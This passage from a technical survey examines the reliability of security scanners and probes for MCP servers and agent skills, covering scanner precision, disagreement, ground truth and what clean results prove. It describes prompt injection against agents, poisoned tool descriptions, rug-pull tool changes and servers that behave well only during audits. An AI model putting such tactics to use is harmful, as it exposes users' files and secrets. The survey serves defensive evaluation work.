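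Across all seven classes, 165 of the 294 findings (56%) were real. This average gives each class equal weight, so the precision a user would see depends on the mix of warnings their servers produce. If most were command injection warnings, a much smaller share would be correct.

Kraishan uses the precision for each class to correct the survey's counts. The scanner reported unauthenticated exposure on 9.57% of servers, and multiplying by the 71% precision for that class gives about 6.8%. The same method reduces the share of servers with any high-severity flaw from 11.14% to about 7.6%. Few surveys make this correction, but its accuracy depends on the labels. One person assigned them all and counted cases that could not be decided as false positives.

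Kraishan also checked for missed flaws by reading 120 files that the scanner had not flagged, and found real problems in two, both cases of token passthrough. Within the checked sample, the scanner therefore found between 94% and 100% of the real flaws in each class. But the full collection had about 244,000 unflagged files, and if the 120 were typical, about 4,000 of those contain a flaw. The scanner reported 4,719 findings in total, many of them wrong, so it may have missed as many flaws as it found. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, and Kraishan acknowledges that the sample can't establish recall for the whole population.

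Having one model review another's findings can raise precision, but the reviewer's own mistakes are easy to overlook. In Trend Micro's study, a second agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed a sample of 2,287 findings and kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser checked those by hand and found that only 93 (21.2%) were real. The second agent had instructions not to report missing authentication, but it reported it in 17% of instances.

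Nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the second agent discarded. Oliveira and Fiser allow that it may have kept only 60% of the real flaws. If so, the original 2,287 findings contained about 155 real flaws, and the agent discarded 62 of them. Checking a random sample of the discarded findings would have narrowed the range of estimates considerably.

### Why rare flaws make most alerts wrong

Precision falls when flaws are rarer, as the earlier example of 30 servers showed, and with a real scanner's error rates it can fall very far. Sun and colleagues found that Cisco's MCP scanner wrongly flagged 24.6% of sound servers and missed 73.1% of flawed ones. Suppose someone uses a scanner with those error rates on 1,000 servers, of which 50 are flawed.

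The scanner flags 26.9% of the 50 flawed servers, or about 13, and 24.6% of the 950 sound ones, or about 234. About 13 of the roughly 247 alerts are therefore correct, a precision of 5.4%. A server picked at random has a 5% chance of being flawed, so an alert barely raises that probability.

In general, if *p* is the share of servers that are flawed, *r* is the share of flawed servers that the scanner flags, and *f* is its false positive rate, then:

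precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

On Sun and colleagues' own test set, half the servers were flawed, and the same rates gave a precision of 52%.

When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than finding additional flaws does. If the scanner found all 50 flawed servers but still flagged 24.6% of the sound ones, only 18% of its alerts would be right. To make half of them right without finding any more flaws, its developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1.4%.

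### Three scanners on one registry

Running several scanners on the same targets may help show which alerts to believe. The largest tests of this idea concern agent skills, such as those that OpenClaw loads. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, runs several scanners on each skill. Some of these scanners look for deliberately harmful skills as well as carelessly written ones.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills from a May 2026 snapshot.

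| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in the skill's code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities, partly using a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills. Exactly one scanner flagged 81.9% of those, and all three flagged only 468.

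The 81.9% is less striking than it seems because SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the other scanners. The scanners would agree as closely as their totals allow if VirusTotal had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, and SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged. Even then, SkillSpector would be the only scanner to flag 27,631 of the 32,856 flagged skills, or 84%.

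SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so the two agree more often than chance would predict. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so they could have agreed almost completely, but VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that static analysis flagged.

Koc and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa values from 0.045 to 0.082, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa can't come close to 1 when two scanners flag very different numbers of skills. For SkillSpector and static analysis, kappa was 0.082 and the highest possible value was about 0.14. For VirusTotal and static analysis, kappa was 0.054 and the highest possible value was 0.91.

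A later study, *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), used a June snapshot of the same registry and a somewhat different set of scanners: VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. The three disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered (38%). Nearly all their agreement was on skills that none of them flagged. When at least one scanner flagged a skill, another disagreed 98% of the time.

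### What disagreement can mean

Two scanners may disagree because they look for different things, in which case both may be right. Koc and colleagues favor this explanation. ClawHub's overall verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, of which VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. The verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 skills, of which VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. This fits what the two scanners examine, since malware is usually in bundled files and excessive permissions are usually apparent from the instructions.

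However, the registry's verdict is weak evidence that the scanners were right, because a language model produces it from inputs that include the results of all three scanners. If VirusTotal wrongly flagged a file and the model repeated the mistake, it would count as a success for VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and treat the verdicts as provisional labels.

Scanners may also detect the same behavior but differ on whether it warrants an alert. One ClawHub skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login session from an app on the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry rated it clean because the skill's description discloses what it does. Both results can be correct, because SkillSpector was flagging powerful access and the registry was judging whether that access was acceptable.

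Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, describe a similar example, a skill for sending voice messages that puts an access token in a command. Snyk's scanner rated this a high-severity risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed the skill with a medium-severity finding about missing warnings to the user. Two other scanners, Socket and Agent Trust Hub, passed it with no finding about the token.

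Scanners can appear to disagree more than they do because they use different names for the same problem. Gao and colleagues translated each scanner's categories into a common list of mechanisms, such as code execution or abuse of permissions, and counted each reported mechanism once per skill. In 79.9% of cases across 386 skills, only one of the four scanners reported the mechanism. The figure was 82.4% for 317 malicious skills checked with a partly different set of three scanners.

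But in some of those cases, the scanners gave different names to the same finding. In one malicious skill, Cisco's scanner and an open-source scanner called Caterpillar both flagged the same line, a command that downloads and runs an installer. Cisco's scanner classified it as a supply chain attack, which became "dependency manipulation" on the common list, while Caterpillar described it as remote code execution. They were therefore counted as having reported different mechanisms.

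Categories with the same name can also cover different things. Caterpillar's data exfiltration category covers sending data out with certain command-line programs, while SkillSpector's also includes collecting secrets and inspecting sensitive folders. When Gao and colleagues compared 90 pairs of categories from different scanners and benchmarks, only one pair had the same meaning, although another 35 overlapped or had one category inside the other.

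### Testing the scanners against human judgment

The remaining explanation for disagreement is that at least one scanner is wrong. Checking this requires judging the skills without relying on the scanners. Xiong and Zhang selected 180 skills from 276 whose current files exactly matched an archived copy. Two reviewers labeled the 180 independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then settled their differences. They decided that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that something specific about the skill called for human review. The following rates are weighted to represent all 276 skills.

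| Scanner | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 39% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 78% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 75% | 15% |

Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed more than three-quarters of the skills the reviewers would have flagged. Its precision looks higher than the language model's, but the sample is too small to establish that.

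The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills should have been flagged. The language model found about 65 of these, and all three scanners together found about 70. Adding the other two scanners therefore caught four or five more skills but also raised about 20 more false alarms. Most of the disagreement between scanners on this question came from errors, and little came from one scanner catching what another missed.

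The result may not be a fair test of VirusTotal, which looks mainly for known malware and was not built to judge whether a skill properly discloses its behavior. ClawHub itself classifies only 0.3% of skills as malicious. At that rate, a pool of 276 skills would contain about one malicious skill, so the test could show little about how well VirusTotal detects them.

Agreement between scanners was not a reliable sign of safety either. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. Gao and colleagues warn that scanners focused on similar mechanisms may miss the same threats, so several clean results may provide little more evidence than one. Scanners can share false alarms for the same reason. Two tools that use a language model to judge whether a description sounds dangerous may well flag the same harmless sentence.

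### Detecting malicious skills

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, built a larger test of whether detectors can recognize malicious skills, using 13 public sources. It contains 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They tested three existing scanners and several simple text classifiers that learn from labeled examples which words are common in malicious skills. The table shows results for the best classifier and the scanners on 839 malicious and 545 benign skills from sources not used to train the classifier.

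| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

In this test, SkillFortify flagged benign skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so a skill it flagged was more likely to be benign than one it didn't flag.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the scanners than it looks in the table, because Wang and colleagues gave them only each skill's main instruction text, without any accompanying scripts, and ran SkillSpector with its language model switched off. SkillSpector's 0% means that its fixed rules found nothing to block in those instructions. The result doesn't apply to the version ClawHub uses.

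The classifier wrongly flagged far more benign skills when they came from sources outside its training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed skills from all sources and split them at random into training and test sets, it flagged 9.4% of benign skills. On new sources it flagged 62.4%, and most of those errors came from a single source. It had apparently learned what benign skills looked like in its training sources and classified skills in an unfamiliar style as malicious. A vendor that tests its detector only on data resembling the training set could report the lower rate in good faith.

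These results get worse when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 30 skills in 10,000 are malicious, close to the share that ClawHub's verdicts suggest. The classifier would catch 29 of them but also flag about 6,200 benign skills. Cisco's scanner would flag only about 110 benign skills, but would probably catch one malicious skill or none. In both cases, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be right.

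### Where the right answers come from

Every error rate depends on ground truth, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct. They can build it in several ways, and each gives some methods an advantage.

One way to build a test set is to collect published flaws. Shi and colleagues found 116 CVE records in the NVD, but only 35 described flaws directly related to open-source MCP servers. They found another 18 flaws by reviewing 147 GitHub issues. Such flaws are real and well documented, but a test based on them will favor tools that work like the ones that found them, and it may include few flaws in authorization or workflow. A list of published flaws also contains no sound servers, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate.

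Expert review can cover both flawed and sound targets. It tends to favor static analysis, because reviewers usually read the same code or text that the scanner analyzed and may accept a plausible path that would fail when run. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers judged whole skills without knowing what the scanners had reported, so they could notice problems that every scanner had missed.

Reproducing an exploit gives the strongest evidence that a flaw is real, but it favors runtime probing. It also undercounts flaws that are hard to trigger, such as those that need a paid account, an unusual configuration or two simultaneous requests. The 82.67% precision that Zha and colleagues measured may therefore understate the share of findings that describe real flaws.

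Researchers can also plant the flaws themselves, so they know where the flaws are. The study *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. That is a poor result, but the total depends on the mix of attacks. If only one of the 12 kinds had involved descriptions, a scanner that caught every poisoned description would have found only ten of the 120 servers. Planted flaws may also be more obvious, or more alike, than those that real developers and attackers produce.

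The easiest way to label skills for a benchmark is to treat the output of other scanners as the truth, but this rewards a tool for repeating their mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not count a skill as benign merely because a scanner had found nothing in it. Of 48,217 candidates, only 2,251 had strong enough evidence to qualify as benign. They also left out 34 skills that had both malicious and benign labels across the sources, though at most three of these had strong enough evidence to qualify as benign. Leaving out doubtful cases makes the labels more reliable, but it may remove some of the skills that are hardest to judge, so a detector may do worse on a real registry than on the benchmark.

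## What a result of no findings shows

Wang and colleagues had good reason not to count a skill as benign just because a scanner found nothing in it. Some scanners return clean results about as often for flawed targets as for sound ones. Sun and colleagues' comparison on 130 flawed and 130 sound servers shows how much the value of a clean result can vary. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of servers are flawed.

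| System | Clean results on flawed servers | Clean results on sound servers | Chance that a server with a clean result is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 | 74 of 130 | 5.6% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 95 of 130 | 98 of 130 | 4.9% |
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 | 130 of 130 | 0.4% |

Without any scan, the probability that a server has a flaw would be 5%. A clean result from Cisco's scanner hardly changes that, and one from MCPSafetyScanner raises it slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. A clean result from VIPER-MCP lowers it to 0.4%, or to about 0.8% if the scanner's miss rate is 16%, the earlier estimate for servers whose flaws it had not discovered itself. These figures apply only to the types of flaw in the test set.

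### A clean static analysis

When a taint analyser reports nothing, it has found no unprotected path from a listed source to a listed sink in the graph it built. If it can't parse the program's language, it has no graph to search. Huang and colleagues ran the static stage of mcp-sec-audit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The tool flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it can't parse, and it gave all seven a risk score of 0.

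Huang and colleagues suggest using the tool to reject a code change automatically if the risk is critical. A JavaScript server with a planted code-execution flaw would pass that check with the best possible score. A scanner's report should therefore distinguish "no findings" from "not analyzed", as Zha and colleagues did when they counted the 9,654 tools that SCAN-MCP could not resolve.

A clean result would prove that a class of injection flaw is absent if five conditions held:

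1. The list of sources includes every place where untrusted data enters the program.
2. The list of sinks includes every operation that could cause this kind of harm.
3. The graph has an edge for every way in which one value can affect another when the program runs, including through libraries, saved files and indirect calls.
4. Every listed sanitizer and guard really does make data safe for the sinks it protects.
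5. The analyser finished its search, and it examined all the code that will run.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose an attack worked despite the clean result. By the first three conditions, the attacker's data must have entered at a listed source and followed edges in the graph to a listed sink. By the fourth, a listed sanitizer would have made the data safe, so the data can't have passed through one. The analyser searches for such paths, so by the fifth condition it would have reported this one. That contradicts the clean result, so the attack is impossible.

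Missing edges in the graph weaken this argument, and practical analysers often leave edges out to save time, for example by skipping library code or ignoring calls they can't resolve. Extra edges don't weaken it, since they can only cause false alarms. An auditor might be able to check all five conditions for a small server with few dependencies, but usually can't check the third for a server that loads hundreds of packages.

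### Failed attempts and the rule of three

Probing gives a different kind of negative result, a count of attempts that failed. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

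Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. The exact formula requires 299 attempts, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests of AI models. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the result can't rule out a rate just under 1%.

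Even a 1% success rate per attempt gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts is at most 5%, a tester would need to make about 5,840 attempts without a success.

Publishing an upper bound with a result of zero shows how high the true rate could plausibly be. *NetInjectBench (2026)*, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that manage computer networks, recorded no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios with one of its defenses. It reports an upper bound of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions, calculated with the Wilson interval. The rule of three, a less cautious method, would give 1.25%.

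Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. In a security test, the method of detection is the oracle. If it can't detect a successful attack, the 300 recorded failures may include some successes. The bound also covers only attempts like the ones the tester made, so 300 rewordings of one attack provide little evidence about a different kind of attack.

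### Attackers who learn from failure

An attacker who studies 99 failures can revise the hundredth attempt, but the calculation gives that attempt the same chance of success as the first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model-driven attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

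The attacker's ability matters as well as its persistence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested became significantly less resistant as the attacking system became more capable.

Adaptive attempts are also harder to count. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an attack with several rounds as one trial with a fixed budget, because the rounds are not independent. If a tester runs 30 searches of ten rounds each and all of them fail, counting 300 attempts gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but counting 30 trials gives about 10%. A single failed search gives an upper bound of 95%, however many rounds it had.

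A search may also find nothing because it has no feedback to guide it. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defense against prompt injection and tests it and other defenses with PISmith, an adaptive attack tool. In most configurations, the score PISmith uses to improve its attacks stayed at zero, so the score could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. *RAISED* rightly does not count these failed attacks as evidence that the defenses resist adaptive attacks.

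### Estimates of residual risk

Fuzzing researchers have looked for a way to measure what remains undiscovered after a long run without a crash, and *STADS* (2018) borrows one from ecology. If an ecologist keeps finding unrecorded species in a forest, the forest probably contains more of them. In software testing, the "species" are parts of the program, or paths through it, that a test input exercises.

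The residual risk is the chance that the next input will trigger an undiscovered bug. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, place it below two other quantities:

residual risk ≤ chance that the next input reaches something new ≤ expected number of new things it reaches

The Good-Turing estimator approximates the probability that the next test input will reach a code element that no earlier input reached. It divides the number of elements that exactly one input has reached by the total number of inputs. If a tester has run 10,000 inputs and five elements have each been reached by only one of them, the estimate is 0.05%.

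This estimate can be far too high because elements often appear together. In Lee and Böhme's example, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one element seen only once. Three of the 100 inputs did, so their estimate is 3%.

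Estimates can also be too low, which is more dangerous. A fuzzer that keeps its most promising inputs and varies them becomes more likely to find a particular bug as it runs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't do this substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. Lee and Böhme tested estimators for adaptive fuzzers on eight programs, and one gave results at least 100 times too low on all of them.

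*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) doubts that fuzzing provides much evidence about undiscovered flaws. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. The paper argues that this method fails for software because testers can't always tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the results aren't statistically independent.

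The two views are partly about different questions. Lee and Böhme estimate how likely the next input is to find something, while the 2023 paper is about how many flaws remain. A program could have many flaws that a particular fuzzer has almost no chance of finding but an attacker might find easily.

Injection flaws are also a problem for estimates based on code coverage. `write_file` may run the same lines for a harmless file path as for one that leads out of the project folder. A tester who counts only newly run code as a discovery could therefore stop making discoveries while the flaw remains.

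### When the model hides the flaw

If the probe goes through an agent, the model's behavior can prevent an attack from reaching flawed code. In the context-sync test described earlier, the agent rewrote a hostile argument, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to produce an effect. Something similar happened with lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages. One of its tools extracts a project number from a web address and puts it into a file path without checking that the value is numeric.

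In the third round, VIPER-MCP supplied a value that would have led outside the intended folder, but the agent replaced it with an ordinary number. A hostile value reached the file system in the fourth round, and VIPER-MCP observed the full effect in the fifth. A tester who stopped after three rounds would have recorded no success on either server.

The following table gives results for the 25 combinations of models that Sun and colleagues tried on the 130 flawed servers. Rows show the model that acted as the agent, and columns show the model that wrote, revised and judged the attacks. Each entry is the number of servers on which an attack succeeded.

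| Model acting as the agent | Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks by Llama-3.3-70B | Attacks by GLM-4-32B | Attacks by Qwen3-235B | Attacks by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84 | 70 | 71 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86 | 80 | 74 | 29 | 0 |
| GLM-4-32B | 86 | 77 | 72 | 26 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 72 | 73 | 22 | 1 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the attacks, they succeeded on at most two servers, whichever model acted as the agent. Sun and colleagues attribute this to refusals. Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 83 servers with Haiku as the agent, so Haiku was not especially resistant in that role. When the model writing and judging the attacks stayed the same, changing the agent changed the result by at most ten servers. Qwen3-235B's low results may reflect weaker attacks or poorer judging, which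 would be harder to notice in a log than a refusal.

A tester who used Claude Haiku 4.5 in both positions would have found no flaws in 129 of the 130 flawed servers. A probe may therefore find nothing because of the model used, even when the server is flawed.

Kaur provides a formula for how much such a failure is worth. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a procedure reports success on a flawed target, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it does so on a sound one. After *n* independent clean results, the odds that the target is flawed change by the factor:

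((1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>))<sup>*n*</sup>

With Claude Haiku 4.5 in both positions, *q*<sub>1</sub>, the probability of a finding when a flaw is present, was 1/130. Even if the procedure never raised a false alarm, one clean result would multiply the odds of a flaw by only 0.99. For the full VIPER-MCP system using GPT-5.4, the factor was 0.08. A tester can estimate *q*<sub>1</sub> by running the procedure on servers with known flaws. If it never succeeds on them, clean results on other servers are no evidence of safety, however many there are.

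Tool descriptions can also hide flaws in the code. Shi and colleagues used 792 hostile prompts to attack flawed MCP servers through GPT-4o, and 56.6% succeeded. They then added security warnings to the tool descriptions without changing the server code, and the success rate fell to 6.7%. Even warnings about the wrong type of flaw reduced it to 9.9%. When they combined accurate warnings with a step in which the model reconsidered each call, only one of the 792 attacks succeeded.

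These are large improvements for users of that agent, but every handler still had its flaw. Anyone who could call the server directly would bypass both the warnings and the model.

### Why results expire

A clean result applies to the version the auditor examined, and a tool can change after its user approves it. *ETDI (2025)* describes a malicious change of this kind, known as a rug pull. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the matching files. A client that checks only the name and version would not ask for approval again.

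The protocol doesn't require the client to ask for the user's consent again even when a server announces a changed tool list, as *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out. *MCP-38* warns of gradual drift, in which small changes that seem harmless individually turn a safe tool into a malicious one. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss this, so it is better to compare each version with the last fully reviewed one.

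Many changes to MCP servers are ordinary maintenance. *MCPEvol-Bench (2026)* catalogues how these servers change, from reworded descriptions to tools replaced with new implementations. Any of these changes can introduce a flaw or make an earlier finding obsolete.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of server descriptions had changed. The descriptions are short registry summaries, not the tool descriptions that models read, and Bharti did not observe how the tools behaved. The figures therefore show how quickly the registry text goes out of date, and security findings may go out of date at a different rate.

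Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about a fifth of the later description changes among known servers. Only 5% of servers had any earlier description change on record, and new servers had no history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole registry.

*ProbeID (2026)* repeated the same tool calls over 77 days and found seven tools whose behavior had drifted. The study excluded another tool, which lists the folders a file server may access, because the change in its output followed a change on the test machine. That exclusion makes sense for a study of servers, but an auditor of a deployment would want to know that the same code now had access to different folders.

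A model update can also change a result even if the server stays the same. The new model might resist more attacks, or it might pass arguments on more faithfully and expose a flaw that tests with the old model missed. Repeating the original test may be impossible. Kurakin and colleagues report that most developers of adaptive attacks don't share their code or attacking models, because of legitimate concerns about misuse.

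A malicious server can behave well during an audit. It might send a harmless tool description to a known security company's address and a poisoned one to everyone else, or wait for a certain date before doing harm. A test from one address on one day would miss both tactics, but reading the code could reveal them if the auditor has the code that the server is actually running.

### Absence by design

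We can most strongly claim that a flaw is absent when the code no longer performs the operation that makes the attack possible. The repair described earlier for bytebot would remove that operation by passing the file path to a fixed program as a separate argument. No shell would read the path, so characters that are special to a shell would be part of the file name.

An auditor could then claim that no value of the path can inject a shell command through this call. The claim covers every possible input, not just those tried, so it holds regardless of what the model outputs, which model the host uses or how long an attacker keeps trying. Dijkstra's remark about testing doesn't apply, because the evidence is the program's text, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from settling the question for one call.

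Even when a defense is in ordinary code, a long series of failed attacks doesn't prove that it can't be broken. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the only defense that held was a filter in application code that checked the model's replies, and no secret got past it in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the rule of three would put the leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the attacker adapted, so that bound may not hold. To claim that no reply could leak a secret, someone would have to show from the filter's code that it catches every form the secret could take.

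The claim about separate arguments holds only if the attacker cannot choose which program runs and the function that starts the program does not use a shell internally. The program itself must also not be a shell, or a script that builds a shell command from its arguments.

Even if all of this holds, other attacks on the same tool remain possible. The path could lead outside the intended folder, and an attacker might then overwrite a system file, because bytebot writes files with administrator privileges. A value that begins with a dash might act as an option and change what the program does. The file could also contain a harmful script that another tool later runs.

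A claim that a tool's handler runs no shell commands doesn't establish who may call the tool, or whether a web page could lead the model to misuse it. The claim also stops being true if a developer later adds a shell command to the handler. A static rule that flags shell calls can check for that after each change, as long as it recognizes every function that starts a shell.
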